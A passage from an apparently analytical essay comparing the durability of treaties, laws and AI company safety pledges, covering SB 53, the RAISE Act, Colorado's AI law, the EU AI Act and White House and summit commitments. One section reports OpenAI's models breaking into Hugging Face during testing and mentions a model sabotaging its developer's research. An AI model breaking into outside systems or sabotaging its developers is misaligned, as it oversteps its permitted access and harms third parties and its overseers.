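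Two law professors, Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, objected that a country may look worse after ratifying because it has let in more observers, who find more abuse. The political scientist Christopher Fariss later argued that monitors had also become stricter over the decades, so a constant score could hide real improvement. When he adjusted for this, ratification was associated with better treatment of citizens. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied that the improvement depends heavily on Fariss's assumptions about which records had kept a constant standard. The dispute is still open, and it applies directly to AI companies, since a company that honestly reports its models' failures can appear less safe than one that doesn't look for them.

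Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), addressed motive more directly. She divided governments into three groups:

- Sincere ratifiers value what the treaty requires and expect to comply.
- Strategic ratifiers don't, but join because their neighbors have joined and staying out would attract criticism.
- "False negatives" agree with the treaty but don't ratify, often because of obstacles in their own legal or political systems.

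Strategic ratifiers resemble companies that make a pledge under pressure. To tell them apart from sincere ratifiers, Simmons relied on clues such as whether a government ratified soon after others in its region. This is weak evidence, as is the date of a company's pledge, because a sincere government may also wait for its neighbors.

Simmons found that treaties improved behavior in some countries, mainly those that were partly democratic or moving toward democracy. Citizens there had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of getting them. A ratified treaty put the issue on the national agenda, gave people something to cite in court and helped them organize. People in stable democracies had less to gain, and people in stable dictatorships had no safe way to use the treaty. On her account, compliance after ratification depends less on whether the government was sincere than on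 whether people in the country can make it keep its commitments.

Leaders cannot always control how a treaty they accept is later used. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile, which had tortured thousands of people, ratified the UN Convention against Torture in September 1988, days before a referendum on his rule. Few people would call that sincere. A decade later, British police arrested him in London at Spain's request. In 1999 Britain's highest court ruled that he had no immunity from extradition for later acts of torture, because Chile had accepted the convention. Britain eventually sent him home on grounds of ill health, but the convention had harmed him more than he can have expected when his government ratified it.

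Selection remains a problem for all this research, because countries that join a treaty may already be more inclined to comply with it. To address this, Yonatan Lupu compared countries that seemed equally willing to join treaties. He found that the convention on women's rights had improved behavior, but he saw no significant effect from the treaties on torture or on civil and political rights. His results are more pessimistic than Simmons's, but he looked for average effects across all countries, while she found effects mainly in one group.

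### From states to companies

Regular elections bring in new governments that can abandon their predecessors' promises, as the United States has done with the Paris Agreement. Companies don't hold such elections, but a new chief executive or owner can have the same effect. States and companies differ more in the threats they face. Estonia fears invasion, while a company that falls behind usually fears losing customers, which is a weaker excuse for breaking a safety promise. The company's excuse is stronger if it sincerely believes that its rival's AI would be dangerous. Nearly all of these withdrawals involved a rival outside the agreement, such as Russia, which never joined the Ottawa Convention, or China, which was never bound by the INF Treaty.

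Company safety policies differ from treaties most in how quickly they can be changed. A company can usually revise its policy overnight, without a vote, a stated reason or a waiting period. The base rates for treaties therefore probably make company promises look more durable than they are. AI summit declarations are also easy to abandon, since a government can stop following one without notifying anybody.

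American policy on landmines is a better guide than the mine ban treaty to how a company policy behaves. The United States restricted its own mines for years without joining the treaty, and presidents repeatedly changed the rules. On 2 December 2025, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, reversed the latest restrictions with a memo. Countries that left the treaty, by contrast, had to notify every other member and the Security Council, explain their reasons in writing and wait six months. A procedure like this won't stop a determined government, but it gave critics time to respond and put the date and reasons for each exit on the public record.

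An AI company could likewise promise six months' notice before it weakens a safety framework. The promise would mean little unless a contract or law required the notice, because the company could otherwise delete the promise overnight too. A court could then order the company to pay damages and comply, whereas most treaties have no comparable way to punish a government that ignores them.

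## Laws passed after a public outcry, including AI laws

A law is harder to abandon than a company's pledge because someone has to persuade a legislature to change it. It could still weaken over time, as other promises do, if legislators passed it only to calm an angry public. Researchers can study how long laws last more easily than how long pledges last, since the public record shows which laws were in force in any given year.

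### Close referendums

In his doctoral research at Stanford, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900.

Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, comparing referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Comparing all approved policies with all rejected ones would be misleading, because popular policies win more votes and probably also survive longer. A measure that gets 50.3% of the vote is hardly more popular than one that gets 49.7%, and bad weather on election day could have reversed the results. If the approved measures are much more likely to be in force decades later, passing them is probably the reason.

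Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in effect 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). After a century, just under 80% of the narrowly approved policies were in place, compared with just under 40% of the narrowly rejected ones. Many rejected policies eventually passed because their supporters tried again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that places where a land-preservation measure had barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than places where one had barely passed.

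Freitas-Groff's explanation is that interest in an issue peaks around the vote and then falls, so the people who might have repealed the policy stop thinking about it. This is nearly the reverse of the fragility argument. A company can quietly drop a pledge once nobody is watching, but to repeal a law someone has to introduce a bill and win a majority, and few people will bother if the issue is no longer in the news.

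Policies that had more news coverage before the election cycle were less persistent, and so were policies that directly affected more people. In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter*, an online discussion of the paper, Freitas-Groff adds that the same was true of policies likely to attract more interest after the vote. He describes the difference as not "hugely dramatic". News coverage is the closest measure of public outcry in his data, so this pattern suggests that laws on well-known issues are somewhat less secure than laws on obscure ones, because people keep reopening the well-known issues.

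He found no evidence that policies built up their own support over time. That counts against Peters and Hogwood's idea that a program's staff and clients come to defend it, at least for state policies of this kind.

The study counts a policy as operative if some version of it is in force, whether or not anyone enforces it, so it is weaker evidence about follow-through. Freitas-Groff also saw signs that policies persist less when legislators can easily adjust them, as they can with taxes. Most duties in AI laws can be adjusted this way, since a legislature can change a deadline, a fine or the size of company that has to comply.

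### Repeals and reforms that unravel

Political scientists who study repeals often use event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that a law ends in a particular year, given that it has survived until then. Jordan Ragusa applied the method to landmark federal laws in *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010). In *Congress in Reverse* (2020), he and Nathaniel Birkhead found that repeals since Reconstruction were most likely when a united party took control of Congress after a long time in the minority. Berry, Burden and Howell's *After Enactment* (2010) followed federal programs from 1971 to 2003 and found that they were more likely to end as the partisan makeup of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created them.

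The main danger to a federal law seems to be that its opponents will win power, much as countries leave treaties when their preferences change. Under a friendly or indifferent Congress, a law can last a long time after the public loses interest in it.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why some reforms last when others unravel. It focuses on reforms that benefit the general public at the expense of organized groups, which should be the easiest to undo once public attention fades. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special deductions in exchange for lower rates, but Congress added new ones in the following years. Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, survived. Congress closed the agency that had set fares, so the airlines had no agency to ask for the old system back, and new airlines and investors built businesses that depended on the new rules.

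Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it removes the institutions its opponents would use and gives other people a reason to invest in it. An AI law that requires outside audits might create an auditing industry that would lobby to keep it, whereas a law that only requires companies to publish documents creates few defenders.

### The regulatory sine curve and the Dodd-Frank Act

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, described a "regulatory sine curve" in which financial rules tighten after a crash and then loosen until the next one. Investors are numerous and scattered, and in normal times few have reason to lobby. After a crash, they are angry enough for ambitious politicians to pass strict rules on their behalf. Then markets recover, investors lose interest, and the banks, which never stopped lobbying, win exemptions, delays and smaller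 enforcement budgets.

Coffee thought reformers should accept this and pass strong laws while they can. He opposed other scholars' proposal that crisis laws expire automatically unless Congress renews them, because renewal would come up just when the public had stopped paying attention.

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Among other things, the act required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, restricted banks from trading on their own account, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress began loosening the law in December 2014, when it used a spending bill to repeal most of a rule that would have pushed some derivatives trading out of insured banks. In May 2018 it raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to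 banks above $100 billion. It also exempted most small banks from the trading restrictions.

The timing fits Coffee's curve well. The Republican victory in the 2016 presidential election also contributed, but 17 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus voted for the 2018 law. Many of them wanted to help smaller banks in their states.

Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the looser rules and softer supervision had made it harder to catch the bank's problems. Other analysts doubted that the old stress tests would have helped, because those tests did not cover a sharp rise in interest rates. Congress did not restore the old threshold in the next two years, so tightening the rules again seems to require a bigger crisis than this one.

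But most of Dodd-Frank was still law fifteen years after it passed. In 2017 the House of Representatives voted to dismantle much more of it, but the bill died in the Senate. Some of the law became stricter over time. In October 2022, twelve years after Congress ordered it, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule that makes companies reclaim bonuses paid on the basis of incorrect accounts. Regulators had still not finished a required rule on risky pay at banks more than a decade after their deadline. In 2025 Congress left the consumer bureau's legal powers in place but nearly halved the maximum it could draw from the Federal Reserve.

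### The EU AI Act

No single scandal prompted the European Commission to propose the AI Act in April 2021. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had made AI a public concern. Conviction therefore played a larger part at the start, and public pressure a larger part later.

The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

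In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of the EU's AI Act. A Commission spokesman said within days that there would be no pause. In November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, mainly on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed were late. The late standards were a real problem, but the Commission could have responded with a much shorter delay or temporary guidance.

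The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the duties will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The same amendment made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning "nudification" apps, which produce fake naked pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban followed the scandal over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

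In one law, the EU postponed duties that most voters had never heard of and banned images that had just appalled them. We would expect this if legislators respond to public attention. But the ban is also much cheaper to obey, because few companies make money from such images and most of the others will hardly notice it, while the high-risk duties affect thousands of ordinary businesses. Attention and cost both favored the ban, so we can't tell from this case how much each one mattered.

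### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them.

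Exactly a year later he signed a lighter bill, SB 53, from the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. It dropped the earlier bill's auditors and general duty of reasonable care. As with the rejected land measures, the campaign had continued after its first defeat. Since 1 January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

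SB 53 gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily, but it lets companies decide most of what they promise. A company that weakens its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore does more to make companies follow their frameworks than to stop companies from weakening them. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The pledge was not in the separate framework Anthropic had written to comply with the law, but even if it had been, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change and a justification.

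Vague wording can also weaken follow-through. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. If this defense works, companies have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks.

The law also had a gap in its reporting rules, which mostly cover incidents that kill or injure someone or greatly raise the risk of a catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the break-in did not trigger any disclosure rule, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

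In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin notes that OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition describes what had just happened at Hugging Face, but it would not obviously cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's research.

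It is hard to say how much conviction was behind OpenAI's request. The company had just suffered a very public failure and already had to monitor its models more closely, so a law that put the same burden on its rivals could only help it. But a company that merely wanted to look responsible could have published another pledge, which would have been much easier to drop. Asking for a legal duty is a somewhat better sign of conviction, though the request places no burden on OpenAI until the legislature acts.

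On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the break-in fell outside SB 53's enforcement rules, the state will probably have to rely largely on other laws. General duties not to harm people are much older than any AI statute, and the AI industry will find it harder to get them repealed. But a lawsuit starts only after the damage has occurred, and it can take years.

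### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with much larger penalties than California's. The act also barred companies from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban is about as close as an American legislature has come to writing a pause pledge into law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, but only after legislators had agreed to amend it. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this version closely tracks California's law. That law does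 not ban the release of dangerous models.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment also delayed enforcement until January 2027. The act now covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas the original defined large developers by computing power. The final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

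Two useful duties survived. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the largest must "implement, publish, and adhere to" a safety framework, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. The amendment also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. Patashnik would probably count this in the law's favor, because an established regulator now has a reason to care about the law. The department could also use this power to make the law stricter without another vote.

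All of these cuts came before anyone had to comply. The governor wanted a law that companies could accept, and her signature gave her the leverage to get one. Fading attention can't explain the cuts, since people were paying at least as much attention to AI in December 2025 as in June.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. Companies that used high-risk AI also had to run risk-management programs and assess their systems' effects every year.

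Colorado's AI law never took effect. It was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature later moved the date to 30 June (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, which is due to start on 1 January 2027. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, list the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the annual assessments among the requirements SB 189 eliminated.

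SB 189 requires companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. Someone who gets a bad result can correct false information and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The new law is broader in one respect, because it covers simple automated checks that would not have counted as AI under the old one.

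Opposition to the 2024 law came from several directions:

- The governor had signed it with "reservations" and later supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts.
- Businesses criticized its cost throughout. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that summer.
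- In December 2025 President Trump singled it out in an executive order as an example of excessive state regulation.
- Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that parts of the law violated the First Amendment and the right to equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side.
- On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

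The legislature acted less than three weeks after the court did. No one can say whether it would have kept the law without the lawsuit, but it had failed for two years to agree on a rewrite, and the lawsuit probably made the matter more urgent.

Conviction played a large part in Colorado's 2024 AI law. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had worked on AI discrimination before most voters had thought about it, and no great scandal prompted the law. He also sponsored its replacement. "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," he said of the 2024 law in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), and he called it "pretty aggressive". The law lost its main duties in two years even though its author believed in it. He may have decided that a weaker law was better than one that a court or Congress would overturn.

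The argument has since moved to the rules that the attorney general must write. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months to comply. The state offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this offer doesn't bind anyone. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem first. The law's effect in its first years will therefore depend mostly on which violations his office chooses to pursue.

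### Federal preemption

Congress could preempt all of the state laws at once by passing a federal law that overrides them. In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed.

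In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration can use one to fund lawsuits and threaten to withhold federal money. A lawsuit can be enough to make a state back down if it already has doubts about its law, as happened in Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested each federal move since the order.

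More recent bills offer supporters of state laws something in return for preemption. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for incident reporting, risk assessments and independent audits. The bill aims to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its audit requirements would go further than California's or New York's, so preemption would not necessarily weaken the commitments that companies now have to keep.

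By early December 2026, no federal law had overridden the state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but now considers a federal standard possible. A bill to set one would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

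### How much legal form protects a commitment

Putting a commitment into law seems to help it last, but the law protects it better from repeal than from being weakened, and protects duties already in force better than duties that haven't yet taken effect. AI laws already show this pattern, though they are recent.

| Duty | Wait before its original start date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California: publish and follow a safety framework (SB 53) | 3 months | Started on time |
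| EU: ban on nudification apps | 4 months | Started on time |
| EU: first bans, such as social scoring | 6 months | Started on time |
| EU: rules for general-purpose models | 12 months | Started on time |
| Colorado: prevent discrimination by high-risk AI | about 20 months | Postponed, then repealed |
| EU: most high-risk duties | 24 months | Postponed by 16 months |

A long wait before a law takes effect gives companies time to prepare, but also time to work out what a duty will cost and to lobby against it. Meanwhile, nobody benefits from the duty yet, and no inspectors' jobs depend on it. Peters and Hogwood's point about timing applies here, because the costs became clear after the law passed but before anyone had a reason to defend it.

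Six duties are too few to prove this, and legislators naturally allow more time for expensive ones. The high-risk rules might have run into trouble whatever their start date. New York is also an exception, because Hochul made her cuts a condition of signing. Even so, a legislature that expects opposition would be wise to have some part of a law take effect quickly.

The laws that have held up best also require the least. SB 53 went through its first year without cuts, but a veto of its predecessor had already eliminated the most expensive requirements. Downs and colleagues would warn against taking SB 53's survival as evidence that a stricter law would have lasted.

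The AI laws give little support to the argument that commitments made under public pressure are more fragile than those made from conviction. Colorado's law, which owed the most to one legislator's conviction, was cut back the most, while the EU's nudification ban, which owed the most to a scandal, took effect on schedule. But the ban had been in force for only three days by 5 December 2026, and complying with it costs little. The comparison therefore shows mainly that conviction does not protect an expensive law from organized opponents.

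How long a rule lasts probably depends more on how many people must agree to change it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It had legal force, but President Trump revoked it alone on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. Opponents of Colorado's AI law needed two years, a special session, a lawsuit and a majority in both chambers to change it, and the state still had an AI law afterward.

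## Follow-through on AI pledges made to governments and at summits

Officials asked AI companies for promises at the White House in 2023 and 2026 and at international summits in between. These promises have no legal force, and governments seldom check whether companies keep them. If commitments made only under pressure are weak, these should be among the weakest.

Not all AI pledges made to governments and at summits have failed, and those that have failed did so in different ways. A company can keep a pledge on time, keep it late or miss it. Some pledges are too vague for anyone to tell which happened.

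### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made the first commitments, brokered by the Biden administration, in July 2023. New AI products were attracting public "fascination as well as concern", O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. This pressure was fairly mild, and some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. Eight more companies signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

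The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. They gave each of the 16 companies a point for every indicator where the company itself had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it was doing what the phrase said.

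The average score was 52%, according to the published version. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The table shows how much the results varied between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Report what models can and can't do | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 1 | 0 |
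| Share information about risks | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-team models | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 0 | 11 |

The figures for model weights come from the paper's abstract. Its detailed score sheet gives Palantir full marks for security instead of zero, which would raise that average to 23%.

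The best result, on labeling, is partly due to the half of the companies that didn't make audio or image models and so satisfied most of the commitment automatically. Without the four labeling indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%. But the eight companies that did make such models averaged 84% on labeling, many of them by following an industry standard they had helped write.

Every company reported its models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since reporting capabilities is also a way to advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

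### Early and late signers

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. The July group's two extra months to act can't explain much of the gap, because both groups had over 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Six of the seven early signers also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety practices. These six had the highest scores, averaging 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024, so the company may have had few people left to do the work. Inflection is only one case, but its score suggests that signing early achieved little by itself.

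This makes it hard to say whether the commitments changed anything. The White House had approached the leading developers first, and they had the most staff, the most powerful models and the most to gain from looking responsible, so they might have scored nearly as well without signing. A company that joined later may have felt more pressure to follow its rivals, or may simply have had a product for which the promises made less sense. Several of the September signers hardly developed models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

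### What public evidence can miss

A company could have kept a commitment and still scored zero on it, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they were doing. This matters most for security, where a detailed description of the defenses could help a thief. The 17% average could therefore reflect weak security, secrecy or both. But some companies did describe their practices, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the low scores.

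Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI scored 100% for red-teaming. But in 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, finishing them in one week, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. An OpenAI whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. A company could publish a truthful account of such tests and still earn the point. Kelman's theory would predict this kind of follow-through from a company that merely complies.

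Other promises were too vague to judge. The companies agreed to offer rewards for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems, and OpenAI received full marks for this. A few months earlier, Transformer had reported that OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models. The program may have changed in the meantime, or both assessments could be correct. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that a program with such gaps "arguably complies with the commitment".

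Two people scored each company for Wang and colleagues, and they initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, largely because of ambiguous wording. "Protecting children" was one of the vaguest phrases. Meta earned that point for working with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that released a slightly weaker model had promised nothing about it. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

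None of this shows the companies' motives. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on each commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether a company did anything it would not have done anyway. A report six months after signing would help, though a company could still describe its old plans as new.

Nobody formally withdrew the voluntary commitments when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The companies had said they intended to follow them until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. But the lack of a formal withdrawal is weak evidence of follow-through, because leaving the commitments in place was no burden to the companies.

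### Bletchley and access for government testers

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported its declaration. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that this was the first major international statement on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. The governments agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies to deal with them, a pledge too vague for anyone to say that a government broke it.

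On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies made a more useful promise, agreeing that governments should help test the most powerful models before and after release. China did not join this agreement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had already announced in June that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models.

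The agreement didn't specify which models the testers would see, how long they would have, or what would happen if they found something dangerous. In April 2024, the press reported that most leading companies had still not let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. One of Anthropic's founders called testing before release a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. Companies worried about delays and about having to repeat the process for every country that asked.

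Access improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American AI safety institute. By the end of the year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The two companies therefore largely did what the governments had asked, but several months later than the governments had hoped. The promise had no deadline, so it is hard to call them strictly late.

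The testers may have helped the promise last. Britain's institute had staff and a budget, and it could offer companies expertise they partly lacked, in areas such as biological weapons. Peters and Hogwood would expect this, since a new agency has its own reasons to keep asking for access after politicians have moved on. But access remained voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump set up a 30-day window in which companies could give US security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but the agencies have no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

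Governments had a mixed record on their own promises. The summit had backed an international scientific report on AI risks, and a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio delivered an interim version in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025. Britain also set up its testing institute. But the British government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, and Ritchie and colleagues noted in 2025 that it had yet to do so. Regulation is much harder to deliver than a report, partly because the government also wants to attract the industry.

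### Seoul and the deadline for safety frameworks

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that outsiders could check more easily. The number of signatories later rose to 20. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The companies also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls this a strong commitment to put safety ahead of commercial pressure, but several companies have since weakened their versions of it.

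Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and eight had not.

| When the framework appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Later in 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| Early 2025, close to the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (draft) |
| Not by December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

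The three companies in the first row had frameworks before they made the Seoul commitment, although Google published its framework only four days before the summit, so they can't be used to judge whether the commitment worked. Of the other 17, nine published a framework within about nine months, seven of them close to the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had built AI for years without a framework, then published theirs within about a week of each other, which is hard to explain without the summit.

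This is fairly good evidence that official pressure can get companies to do something concrete, even without a penalty. The deadline probably helped, because journalists and researchers could check that day which companies had published a framework. But publishing a document takes little effort, and a company that has kept this promise may have done nothing about its thresholds.

xAI's case falls between the categories. Elon Musk's company published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to unspecified future models, and said that it would issue a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the new version in August. A count on the day of the Paris summit would have credited xAI with a framework, while a stricter reader would say that it kept its promise six months late.

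No single explanation fits all eight missing companies. Inflection had largely stopped competing to build the most powerful models, and some of the others had never been among the leaders, so they may have thought the promise hardly applied to them. Mistral is harder to excuse on those grounds. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but Zhang and colleagues stress that the problem is not specific to China.

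The Chinese companies may also care more about a different audience. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers signed separate safety commitments under a state-backed industry association, promising to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterward. A survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. One of the others, DeepSeek, had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results, so that testing would not show up in a count of public documents.

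By 2026, laws in California and the European Union required the largest developers to have safety frameworks. For those companies, the Seoul promise was useful mainly as a trial run for the laws, since legislators could copy a practice that most leading companies had already accepted.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had a safety framework before the Seoul summit, but whether it was keeping its promises was still disputed. On 25 March 2025, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on its safety tests. It had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on important new models, and had promised in Seoul to be open about how it assessed risks and how outsiders, including governments, took part.

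Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model. On 16 April Google published a short report with little detail about dangerous capabilities. It published a fuller version on 28 April, nearly five weeks after the release.

That August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, had organized the letter and protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. The lawmakers wanted Google to publish its reports when it released a model and to say clearly which government agencies had tested it. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that it had shared the model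 with Britain's institute, but only after the release.

Google published its report late by the ordinary meaning of its promises, since people could use the model for a month before they could read about its risks. It is less clear whether Google broke the Seoul commitment, which set no deadline for a report on each model and allowed companies to explain how, "if at all", governments were involved. Google could also defend itself by pointing to the model's "experimental" label, because none of the promises specified whether experimental releases counted.

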